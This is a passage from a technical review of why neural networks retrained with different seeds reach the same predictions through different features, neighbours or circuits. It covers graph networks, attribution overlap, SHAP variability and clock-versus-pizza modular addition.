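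The hypotheses are also in tension. If churn results from the use of different features, it should be highest at nodes where the features differ most. But Roth and Liebig predict that Influence Difference is similar at stable and unstable nodes, and their correlations are consistent with this. Both claims can hold only if something else, possibly redundancy, determines whether a given difference changes the predicted class.

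Suppose a document has four neighbours. Network $f$ gives them 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of the influence, and network $g$ gives them 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%. The relative difference is 40% for each neighbour, so the Influence Difference is 40% whatever the neighbours' subjects are. If all four are biology papers, both networks are likely to predict biology. If the first two are biology papers and the last two are chemistry papers, biology has 60% of the influence in $f$ and chemistry has 60% in $g$, so the predictions may well differ.

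If this explanation is right, nodes with a higher Influence Difference should be less stable when their neighbours belong to different classes, but Influence Difference should matter little when the neighbours all belong to one class. Roth and Liebig did not test this. Combining all the nodes would weaken the correlation but should not remove it. On Computers, almost half of the GATs' predictions differed between runs, so there were enough unstable nodes for a correlation to appear. Yet the correlation was +0.05, which means that stable nodes had a slightly higher Influence Difference than unstable ones.

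The number of neighbours a node has could be hiding a relationship between Influence Difference and prediction stability. If a node has only one neighbour, that neighbour has a share of 100% in both networks, so the Influence Difference is zero. Klabunde and Lemmerich found that predictions tend to be less stable for peripheral nodes, many of which have few neighbours. Low Influence Difference and instability would then often occur together for a reason unrelated to what the networks learned. This could cancel out a real tendency for stability to fall as Influence Difference rises. Comparing nodes with the same number of neighbours would help show whether that tendency exists.

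### Weak neighbours and misleading gradients

Influence Difference counts every neighbour of a node equally, including those that hardly affect the prediction. Suppose a node has ten neighbours. In one network, the main neighbour has 99.1% of the influence and the other nine have 0.1% each. In a second network, the main neighbour has 97.3% and the others have 0.3% each. The relative difference is 100% for each of the nine weak neighbours, so the Influence Difference for the node is 90%. But the two networks distribute only 1.8% of the influence differently, and both depend almost entirely on the same neighbour.

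Taking half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares would avoid this problem. The result would be 1.8% here and 80% in the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

Neighbours with little influence on a prediction may have raised some of the reported values. For GATs, Influence Difference was lowest on CiteSeer, where documents have fewer than three neighbours on average, and highest on Photo and Computers, where products have more than 30. However, the graphs also differ in many other ways.

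Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, found that unimportant edges get less consistent scores even within a single network. They studied networks that score the importance of each edge and then classify the graph using the scored edges. When they ran a network again on its own scored graph, some scores changed. On artificial graphs with known important edges, the changes fell mainly on unimportant edges. A strong penalty on long explanations made the scores of important edges more sensitive, but at the highest setting accuracy also dropped from over 95% to 81%. This experiment did not involve retraining, but if new seeds have a similar effect, much of the Influence Difference between runs comes from neighbours that matter little.

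Using logits creates a different problem. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If that amount depends on the input, the logits' gradients change even though the probabilities do not.

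For example, suppose a node has two neighbours whose inputs are single numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in a task with two classes. Network $f$ has the logits $x_1 + x_2$ and $0$. Network $g$ adds $4x_1$ to both, which gives $5x_1 + x_2$ and $4x_1$. The difference between the logits is $x_1 + x_2$ in each network, so the networks give the same probabilities for every input. In $f$, the two neighbours each have an influence score of 1, so their shares are 50% each. In $g$, the scores are 9 and 1, so the shares are 90% and 10%. The Influence Difference is 95%.

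This is more troubling than the case behind Proposition 1, where the two networks would produce different outputs if the neighbours' inputs were no longer identical. Here, no input could reveal a difference. It isn't known how often training produces such terms, and Srinivas and Fleuret note that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers are informative about how the output responds to larger changes. Comparing gradients of the probabilities would be safer, because adding the same amount to all logits does not affect those gradients.

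A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark of explanation methods for graph networks, reports that gradient-based explanations had the lowest fidelity to the networks' predictions in node classification, although they did relatively well in most graph classification tests. A more direct experiment would delete one neighbour at a time and compare how each network's predictions change. Roth and Liebig delete edges in DropDistillation, their method for training one network to match another, but they do not use the deletions to measure which neighbours each network relies on.

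### Small networks and noisy stability scores

The GATs in these measurements were small, with between 5,300 and 135,000 parameters. Roth and Liebig chose this size so that a larger network would perform noticeably better. On Computers, the larger network was 81% accurate, compared with 65% for the small ones. Churn was three to seven times as high as Klabunde and Lemmerich had measured for GATs on the same five graphs. They conclude that improving a network's performance almost always makes its predictions more stable, so the results from these small GATs may not carry over to better networks.

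The GCN results are even weaker evidence. Their accuracy on Computers had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points between runs, so many pairs must have combined a fairly good network with a poor one. Five runs also make only ten pairs, and one unusual run affects four of them.

Another weakness of the correlations is that a single pair of networks gives a noisy measure of a node's stability. If 30% of pairs disagree at a node, it still counts as fully stable in the other 70%. Suppose that pairs disagree half the time at 40% of the nodes and never at the rest. Even a perfect measure of each node's instability would then have a correlation of only about 0.61 with the result from one pair.

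With this much noise, a true correlation of −0.46 between entropy and stability would appear as −0.28. The connection with mixed neighbours may therefore be stronger than it appears in the table. But noise is a poor explanation for the lack of a correlation with Influence Difference, because a measured correlation of 0.05 would correspond to a true one of only 0.08.

### Redundant neighbours or difficult nodes

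Entropy is also a common indicator of a node's difficulty. *Confidence-based Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) calculated the same quantity on a citation graph and found that GCNs and GATs were less accurate on nodes where it was higher. *CLNode* (2022), a training method that reduces the role of difficult nodes, uses nearly the same formula to find them. The reasoning is that combining neighbours from several classes gives the node an unclear representation.

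Difficulty alone could thus produce the negative correlations, because mixed neighbours lead to more errors and wrong predictions change between runs far more often than correct ones. The two explanations partly overlap, since having several neighbours that point to the same class may be what makes a node easy to classify. But redundancy in Roth and Liebig's sense also means that different networks get the same answer from different neighbours. Supporting this would require showing that low entropy goes with stability even among nodes that the networks classify equally accurately, or that stable predictions stay the same when the most influential neighbours are removed.

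Low entropy is also an imperfect sign of useful redundancy, because it shows only that the neighbours share a class, which may differ from the node's own. A chemistry paper that cites only biology papers has an entropy of zero, and networks would probably misclassify it as biology in every run.

Even neighbours of the correct class don't always help. Loveland, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks*, analysed a simplified network for two classes. Every node in their model has $d$ neighbours, and a share $h$ of the neighbours of each training node belongs to its own class. If this share is $h + \alpha$ for a new node, the network gives it the following scores for the correct and the wrong class:

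$$(1 + b\alpha,\; -b\alpha), \qquad b = \frac{d}{1 + d(2h - 1)}.$$

Suppose each training node has four neighbours, only one of which is in its own class. Then $h = 0.25$ and $b = -4$. For a new node whose four neighbours are all in its own class, $\alpha = 0.75$ and the scores are −2 and 3, so the network misclassifies it, because it was trained on nodes whose neighbours were mostly in the other class. This matters less for standard citation graphs, where most edges join documents of the same class, but it limits how far one can generalise from entropy to redundancy.

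### Later evidence on different seeds

More recent work still treats the problem as real. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, for example, lists making the same predictions from different evidence as one of three ways equally accurate models can differ. No study seems to have repeated Roth and Liebig's measurements with larger networks, but two have compared explanations between models trained with different random seeds.

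In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that graph networks that select an explanation as part of making a prediction gave inconsistent explanations when trained with different seeds. They attribute this to redundancy, which arises when training does too little to keep explanations short, and found that combining several networks reduced the problem. Their results support the idea that redundancy lets retrained networks arrive at different explanations. They are weaker evidence that the networks need different parts of the graph, because the surplus parts of an explanation may contribute little to the prediction.

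*GRAFT* (2026) compares the input features, such as words in documents, that matter most to a network across a whole graph. It measures the overlap between seeds as the number of features selected in both runs divided by the number selected in at least one. The overlap was 0.90 for GCNs on Cora and 0.11 for GATs on CiteSeer. If both runs select the same number of features, they share about 95% of them in the first case and 20% in the second. The overlap evidently depends on the data and the network's design.

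Overlap is low on CiteSeer, yet Roth and Liebig measured their lowest Influence Difference for GATs on the same graph. Both results would make sense if retrained networks distributed influence among a document's neighbours in fairly similar proportions but responded to different words in them. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different networks.

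## Classifiers that predict the same class from different input features

Researchers can make much the same comparison on tables and images as on graphs, with columns or pixels in place of a node's neighbours. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues did this with pools of 100 models. They compared two models only on inputs for which both predicted the same class, so a difference in predictions cannot explain their results. They used attributions, which are scores that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction.

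### Four ways to credit a feature

Apicella and colleagues used four attribution methods.

| Method | How it scores a feature |
|---|---|
| Vanilla gradients | Rate at which the class score changes when the feature changes slightly |
| Integrated gradients | Average of that rate on a straight path from a neutral input (such as a black image) to the actual one, times the feature's total change |
| Occlusion | Drop in the class score when a neutral value replaces the feature |
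| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Share of the class score that reaches the feature when each layer passes the score back to the layer below, in proportion to contributions |

These methods can disagree about a single network. Suppose a network's score for "car" is $\min(w + h, 1)$, where $w$ is 1 if wheels are visible and $h$ is 1 if headlights are visible. For an image with both, the score is 1. A slight change in either feature leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero. Hiding either feature alone also leaves it at 1, so occlusion gives both features zero. Integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5, because both contribute equally as the score rises from 0 to 1 along the path.

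Redundant features therefore make attributions hard to interpret.

### Top-k overlap and chance

To compare two attributions, Apicella and colleagues take the $k$ features with the highest scores in each model. If these form the sets $A$ and $B$, the top-k overlap is

$$S_k = \frac{|A \cap B|}{k}.$$

They set $k$ to 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of all features. Two random choices of 10% of the features overlap by 10% on average, because each feature in $A$ has a one in ten chance of being in $B$, and two random choices of 25% overlap by 25% on average. An overlap of 30% is therefore three times the chance level for the top 10% of features but only 1.2 times the chance level for the top 25%.

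### Varying starting weights, data order and dropout

Three of the five data sets were tables: spoken letters described by 617 acoustic measurements (ISOLET), handwritten digits described by 64 pixel values, and artificial waveforms described by 21 numbers. The other two were image sets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the latter containing small pictures of clothing. Apicella and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers for the tables and a 20-layer ResNet for the images.

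For each data set and batch size, they trained four pools of 100 models. They varied only the starting weights in the first pool, only the data order in the second, only the random choices of dropout in the third, and all three in the fourth. They then formed empirical Rashomon sets from each pool, with margins between 0.1 and 3 percentage points of accuracy.

On the tabular data, new starting weights generally lowered the overlap in credited features most, to about the level seen when everything varied. The overlap was higher between models that differed only in data order or dropout. The pattern was similar for all four attribution methods. On the images, the source of randomness mattered much less. Summers and Dinneen had similarly found that every source of randomness had nearly the same effect on churn on CIFAR-10.

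The number of good models did not reliably indicate how much they differed. On the tabular datasets, new starting weights often produced the smallest Rashomon sets, because accuracy varied more between runs. On ISOLET with batches of 32, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 percentage points with new starting weights and 0.9 with new dropout choices. Yet these small sets had the highest ambiguity and the lowest overlap. On the image datasets, widening the margin for inclusion added many more models but hardly changed the overlap.

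Apicella and colleagues suggest that image networks may learn similar basic visual features from any starting weights, and that chance agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% contains about 307 values. With more features, two models are more likely to share at least one by chance, but the average chance overlap is still 10%. For the waveforms, the top 10% is only two features. Two random pairs of features have none in common 81% of the time, and the occasional matches bring the average overlap to about 10%.

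The tables and images had different network designs and learning rates (0.001 for the tables and 0.1 for the images), so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. Weights that change little during training keep some of their random starting pattern, which can affect the attributions. In the pools that varied only data order or dropout, all models had the same starting weights, so part of their high overlap may come from those weights rather than from what the models learned from the data. Comparing attributions before and after training would help test this.

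### The same labels with arbitrary gradients

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that two classifiers can predict the same class for every input and still have almost entirely different gradients. Their proof starts with any two-class classifier and any unrelated function $g$ that is continuous, bounded and piecewise differentiable. They add a constant to $g$ that makes it positive wherever the classifier predicts the first class, and another that makes it negative wherever the classifier predicts the second. The sign of the new function gives the original classes. Adding a constant doesn't change a gradient, so the new function has the same gradients as $g$ except in a narrow strip along each decision boundary, where they shrink the function's values to zero to keep it continuous.

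Black and colleagues conclude that models may make the same predictions for different reasons, but their theorem also shows why gradients are weak evidence of those reasons. If two classifiers predict the same class for every possible input, removing any feature has the same effect on both predictions. Their gradients can therefore reveal differences in the scores, but not in what determines the class.

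Black and colleagues also measured how much trained networks differ, which the theorem doesn't show. For each of five tabular datasets, they trained 500 small networks with different starting weights and compared the gradients of 24 of them. In a second experiment, they changed one training example instead of the starting weights. As a baseline, they compared attributions for different inputs within one network.

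| Data set | Inputs on which any of 24 networks disagreed (new starting weights) | Top-5 overlap, new starting weights | Top-5 overlap, one training example changed | Top-5 overlap, different inputs in one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57% | 27% | 49% | 20% |
| Seizure | 6% | 12% | 25% | 14% |
| Warfarin | 10% | 67% | 92% | 37% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 8% | 76% | 91% | 55% |
| Adult | 9% | 83% | 89% | 46% |

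The last column is from the experiment with new starting weights. Overlap was higher on every data set when only one training example changed, which fits the finding of Apicella and colleagues that starting weights matter most for tabular data.

Predictions and attributions differ most sharply on the Seizure dataset, which contains recordings of brain activity. All 24 networks agreed on the class of 94% of the recordings, but two networks shared on average only 0.6 of their five most important features (12%) for the same recording. This is above the chance level of 3%, but no higher than the overlap between one network's most important features for different recordings.

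However, the 178 features are successive readings, and neighbouring readings probably contain much the same information. If two networks respond to the same spike but the readings credited for their predictions are a moment apart, the measured overlap is zero. Neighbouring pixels in an image can cause the same problem. Grouping neighbouring readings or pixels before the comparison would reduce it.

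The low overlap on German Credit has other possible causes. The networks often predicted different classes, and Black and colleagues included those cases in the comparison. They also turned the 20 original attributes into 61 columns, with separate columns for the categories of an attribute such as credit history. Two networks that rely on different categories of the same attribute would therefore count as using different features.

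### Selective ensembles

To address unstable predictions, Black and colleagues propose a selective ensemble, a group of networks that votes on each input and abstains unless a statistical test shows that the leading class is far enough ahead of the runner-up. At the usual 5% significance level, an ensemble of ten networks needs a vote of at least nine to one if only two classes receive votes. An ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote would occur 6.25% of the time with coin tosses.

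With ten or more networks per ensemble, no two ensembles predicted different classes for the same test input. This consistency required ensembles of ten to abstain on 29% of German Credit applicants and on 3% to 6% of inputs in the other data sets, including two image data sets.

The attributions of ensembles were also more alike than those of single networks, but this doesn't mean that the networks inside them had become more alike. Suppose the attributions of two single networks have a correlation of $r$, and the parts they don't share are independent. The averages of two groups of $n$ networks then have a correlation of

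$$\frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

For German Credit, the correlation between single networks was 0.28. With 15 networks in each group, the formula gives 0.85. An ensemble can therefore have a stable explanation even if its members' explanations vary widely.

### Noise in the explanation

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, studied networks that detect oedema (fluid build-up) in chest X-rays. They fine-tuned the same pre-trained network with different seeds and reported that the resulting networks' explanations were only 33% consistent.

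This doesn't mean that the networks shared a third of their important features. For each pair of networks, Watson and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell which network an attribution came from. If that classifier is right with probability $M$, the consistency of the pair is

$$1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|.$$

A consistency of 33% means that the classifier distinguishes the two networks' attributions with about 83% accuracy. The score measures how easy it is to tell the attributions apart, and this may depend on a trivial difference. If one network's attributions always gave a single corner pixel a slightly higher value, the classifier could identify that network every time. Consistency would then be zero, even if both networks had the same top features.

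For comparison, support vector machines, which like logistic regression have a single best solution, reached 94% on handwritten digits.

The 33% figure is for SHAP, a popular attribution method. SHAP starts with feature values from other examples, replaces them one at a time with the input's own values, and measures how much each replacement changes the output. It then averages each feature's effect over different orders of replacement. Trying every combination of features is usually too slow, so the software samples some of them, and a second run can give a different explanation of the same prediction by the same network.

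*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that confidently predicted a bad credit risk. One run of SHAP on this prediction ranked the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan highest, while another ranked savings, the state of the current account and credit history highest. Someone comparing two networks could easily mistake this kind of variation for a difference in what the networks had learned.

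Hwang and colleagues used separate seeds for training and explanation so they could vary one at a time. They first retrained the model with the explanation settings fixed, then repeated the explanation on a single model. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the smaller data sets (392 and 988 examples), while repeating the explanation caused more on the larger ones (about 45,000 each). SHAP explanations were unstable even when the model's predictions were confident.

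Watson and colleagues argue that the inconsistency comes from the networks, not the explanations. One of their checks was infidelity, which measures how well an attribution predicts the change in a network's output when the input changes. Infidelity correlated only weakly with consistency. But this doesn't show that the attributions were accurate, since they could have been similarly inaccurate for consistent and inconsistent models.

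Gradients don't involve random sampling, so sampling noise cannot explain the low overlaps that Black and colleagues found. But the choice of attribution method still matters. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four data sets and found that they often disagreed about the same model. Apicella and colleagues' finding is more convincing because the same pattern appeared with all four methods they used, though three of these use gradients or pass scores back through the same weights.

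### Trees, linear models and neural networks

Attributions can also differ because the models have different structures. A linear model adds up the effects of its features, so an extra year of education changes the score by the same amount for everyone. A tree-based model combines many sequences of yes-or-no questions, so the effect of education can depend on experience. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tested whether attributions identify the same features as important for both kinds of model when they predict the same class.

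The main experiment used 24 data sets and only the test inputs for which four tree-based models and a linear one all predicted the same class, on average 68% of the inputs. For each pair of models, Thackshanaramana ranked the features by each model's SHAP values and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the linear one. A further experiment included neural networks.

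| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share of comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.51 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model determines the explanation. However, type seems to matter little for neural networks, since two neural networks ranked the features only slightly more alike than a neural network and a linear model did. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this complicates the conclusion and suggests that random differences in training are responsible.

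Another experiment was meant to rule out the effect of training. With the same split of the data into training and test sets, XGBoost (a tree-based method) and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.37. Two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. But at its default settings XGBoost makes no random choices, so the two runs probably produced the same model. The result is therefore weak evidence about methods whose training is random.

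The size of the gap also depends on the attribution method. With SHAP, the average correlation between tree-based models was 0.26 higher than between tree-based and linear ones. The difference was only 0.08 with LIME, which explains each prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. Thackshanaramana used different SHAP algorithms for trees and logistic regression, which may account for part of the gap with SHAP.

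Even a stable difference in credited features can be hard to interpret. On the Adult data, XGBoost's predictions were credited mostly to marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were credited to education, sex and age. But "relationship" has categories such as husband and wife, so XGBoost could get much of the same information from it as from sex. An auditor who overlooked this might conclude that only logistic regression uses information about sex.

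### Insurance models with readable feature effects

Models that add up a separate effect for each feature, plus effects for some pairs of features, don't need attributions. Côté and Côté (2026) studied such models in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*. The effect of a car's age, for example, is a curve that anyone can plot and compare before and after retraining. Côté and Côté measure the difference between two versions of a model by squaring the change in each effect, adding up the squares and averaging over the policyholders.

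Suppose a driver's age adds 0.3 to the score in the old model and the car's age subtracts 0.1. In the new model, each adds 0.1. Both pairs total 0.2, so the predicted risk is the same, but the squared changes in the two effects sum to $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$. This figure contains no explanation noise, because the effects are the terms the model itself adds to compute the score.

Côté and Côté found such cases in three car insurance datasets. Small changes in the features' effects for a policyholder left the prediction nearly unchanged, but large changes sometimes did too, because they could cancel out. In one dataset, the two versions of the more flexible models differed most for very old cars, which had few examples. Some versions also selected different pairs of features.

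These results confirm that similar predictions can come from different feature effects. They don't show how often changing only the seed would cause this, because Côté and Côté also added new data before retraining. They avoided much of the change by building the new model on top of the old one's predictions. For the most flexible readable model, this cut their measure of change (the square root of the average) by about half in eight of nine tests. Accuracy usually fell by less than 1%.

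### Removing the credited features

Most neural networks cannot be read in this way, but we can test an attribution by removing the features it identifies. Suppose networks $f$ and $g$ both classify a photograph as a car, and we attribute the prediction to the wheels in $f$ and the headlights in $g$. Hiding each feature in turn, and then both, shows whether the networks depend on different features. The table gives invented scores for "car" in three possible cases, with $f$ first and $g$ second.

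| Hidden | Different features | Same feature | Both features, either one enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Wheels | 0.30, 0.94 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.94, 0.93 |
| Headlights | 0.93, 0.28 | 0.94, 0.93 | 0.93, 0.94 |
| Both | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.30 | 0.26, 0.27 |

In the first case, the attributions reflect a real difference. In the second, both networks depend on the wheels, so the attribution for $g$ was misleading. In the third, the networks use both features in the same way, and the attributions happened to highlight different ones. The test has to include hiding both features, because hiding one at a time would not distinguish this third case from one in which neither feature matters.

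The test needs several controls. Hiding an equal number of random pixels shows how much the scores fall from damage to the image alone. Whatever replaces the hidden pixels should look natural, because a grey patch could itself affect the prediction, and do so differently in each network. Repeating the SHAP explanation for each network shows how much the credited features vary without retraining. Recording scores as well as predicted classes also helps.

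Apicella and colleagues used occlusion scores to measure how each model responds to losing a feature. Overlap compares only which features rank highest, not how much either prediction depends on them, and the study did not test how removing the features credited for one model's predictions affects both models. Apicella and colleagues therefore treat low overlap as evidence about attributions, not as proof that the models work by different mechanisms. Infidelity, as Watson and colleagues used it, comes closer to that removal test, but it checks each attribution only against the network it explains.

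Another approach, which doesn't use attributions, is to compare predictions on inputs designed to separate possible explanations. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in science, reports an experiment in which models predicted the results of genetic crosses. Models that differed only in their seeds were nearly equally accurate on ordinary test data but gave different answers to hypothetical questions. When the models also received a label for the type of cross, their answers differed much less. The original data evidently fit more than one rule, and models with different seeds learned different rules.

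## Small networks that add numbers by different procedures

No test set covers every possible photograph or patient, so two networks that agree on all the test data may still disagree elsewhere. Modular addition avoids this problem because every possible input can be tested. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$. Hours on a clock work this way with $p = 12$. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock because 13 leaves a remainder of 1. A network can learn the task by treating each possible remainder as a class. With $p = 59$, there are only 3,481 pairs of numbers to test. Two networks that get every pair right have a churn of exactly zero, and there are no other inputs on which they could disagree.

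In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with $p = 59$. They used 80% of the pairs for training and kept only the networks that classified all the other pairs correctly. Some of these networks seemed to add by multiplying coordinates and others by averaging them. Later papers dispute that these are different algorithms.

### Adding angles by multiplication

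Both procedures start by placing the numbers on a circle, an arrangement that the networks learn in training. The number $a$ gets the point

$$(\cos wa,\; \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p},$$

where the whole number $k$ sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie. With $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, each number is 30° further round than the one before, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

The procedure called the clock, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. For 10 and 3 the total is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. The network has only the coordinates of the points, so it needs the trigonometric identities

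$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

The coordinates are (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. The identities give (0.87, 0.5), which is the point at 30°. The network then scores each possible answer $c$ by how close it lies to this point:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The answer 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

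Every term in the identities multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. A transformer can form these products with attention, which combines the inputs' vectors using weights computed from the inputs. A weight that depends on one number can therefore multiply a vector that represents the other.

### Averaging two points

The procedure that Zhong and colleagues call the pizza takes the midpoint between the two points. For 10 and 3, this is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, the position of 1. The numbers 6 and 7 also add to 1 on a 12-hour clock. Their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 195°, but doubling gives 390°, the same position as 30°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which pair of opposite pizza slices a midpoint falls in.

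Doubling an angle doesn't require multiplying the inputs. It can rely on the approximation

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t,$$

and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, one for positive inputs and one for negative ones. In the example, a simple version of this method puts the doubled angle at 27° instead of 30°, which is still closer to 1 than to any other number. In one network that Zhong and colleagues took apart, 44 neurons worked together on a single circle and approximated the doubling closely.

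The score for an answer $c$ is now

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos \frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. This distance depends on the difference between the two inputs, so the network's answer is much weaker for some pairs of inputs than for others.

| Pair ($p = 12$) | Correct answer | Its clock score | Lead over the next answer | Its pizza score | Lead over the next answer |
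|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The pizza procedure fails for 1 and 7 because they lie on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The pair 2 and 8 has the same midpoint but a different sum. If $p$ is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite. With $p = 59$, the extra factor falls as low as 0.027 but never reaches zero, so the correct answer still gets the highest score for every pair.

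With leads this small, a small error can change the answer. The networks use several circles with different values of $k$, so two numbers that are close together on one circle can be nearly opposite on another.

### Measures that separate the procedures

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers, one with standard attention and one with constant attention, whose weights don't depend on the inputs. They expected the standard network to use the clock procedure and the constant-attention network to use the pizza procedure, and they used two measures to tell the procedures apart.

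Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly an output score responds to small changes in each of the two input vectors. It is the cosine similarity between the score's gradients with respect to the two vectors, averaged over many combinations of inputs and answers. In the pizza procedure, the score depends only on the sum of the two vectors, so the same change to either has the same effect and the similarity is 1.

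Distance irrelevance measures whether the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between the inputs:

$$\text{distance irrelevance} = \frac{\text{average spread of correct scores among pairs with the same } a-b}{\text{spread of correct scores among all pairs}}.$$

The spread is the standard deviation. A low value suggests a pizza, because pairs with the same difference then have similar scores.

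| Measure | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Zhong and colleagues also removed all but one circle from each network. The constant-attention network then failed completely when the inputs differed by certain amounts, as the pizza formula predicts, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. For single circles of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the output scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

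The evidence that the standard network is a clock is weaker. In a pure clock, the similarity between the two gradients is $\cos w(a-b)$ on each circle, which averages to zero over all pairs. The measured 33% is well above zero, so the network was probably doing something besides multiplying coordinates.

### How the design shifts the procedure

Zhong and colleagues tested what determines the procedure by blending the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to use the pizza procedure, while those with mostly standard attention tended to use the clock. The transition was fairly sharp, and in wider networks it came at a higher share of standard attention. The researchers suggest that extra width strengthens the ordinary layers more than the attention, where each weight is still a single number.

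The boundary between clock and pizza networks is not absolute. Zhong and colleagues found, "after several tries", a very wide network with fully standard attention that used the pizza. Other networks fell between the two procedures, possibly because they used the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. In one network with standard attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

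Most networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the accurate one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not determine how those networks add.

### The case for a single algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that networks using the clock procedure, networks using the pizza procedure and networks without attention all carry out one abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a modular sum into smaller ones. For example, one can find 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock from the sum's remainders after division by 3 and by 4. Both remainders are 1, and 1 is the only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders,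 so the answer is 1.

Since 59 is prime, it can't be split in this way, but circles can play a similar role. A neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, which narrows down the answer but doesn't fully determine it. Other circles group the numbers differently, and only the correct answer scores highly on every circle.

McCracken and colleagues prove that a few circles are enough. For $p = 59$, a network with five circles at random values of $k$ has at least a 90% chance of scoring the correct answer above every other by at least a tenth of the correct answer's score. For $p = 5{,}900$, nine circles give the same guarantee. In experiments, the number of circles also grew roughly with the logarithm of $p$. Accuracy stayed at 100% in a wide range of settings when they replaced the neurons' activity with fitted sine waves.

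This argument is compatible with the distinction that Zhong and colleagues draw. McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits can compute the same features very differently. They compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the circuits themselves are essentially the same. They examine the first layer of neurons after attention. Before the ReLU, each neuron computes approximately

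$$\cos(wa + \phi_1) + \cos(wb + \phi_2),$$

where training sets the shifts $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the neurons for one circle together contain only the sum of the two input points, as in the pizza. If the shifts vary independently, the neurons contain both points separately. A pure clock, in which this layer would already contain the position of $a + b$, is impossible under these assumptions.

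Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on Zhong and colleagues' published clock and pizza networks. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons for a circle, and the points formed the disc expected from adding the inputs. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and most neurons in both designs responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together on their circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock does not occur naturally in practice.

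This is strong evidence against a clean division into clocks and pizzas, and it fits the 33% gradient symmetricity of the supposed clock. But the two designs aren't identical. Some neurons in the standard-attention networks also contained a term that depends on $a + b$, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. When they recalculated the two older measures on every combination of inputs and answers, the designs' scores overlapped but still differed significantly. They describe the designs as very close on all measures, although they rate the difference in gradient symmetricity as "very strong" in their table.

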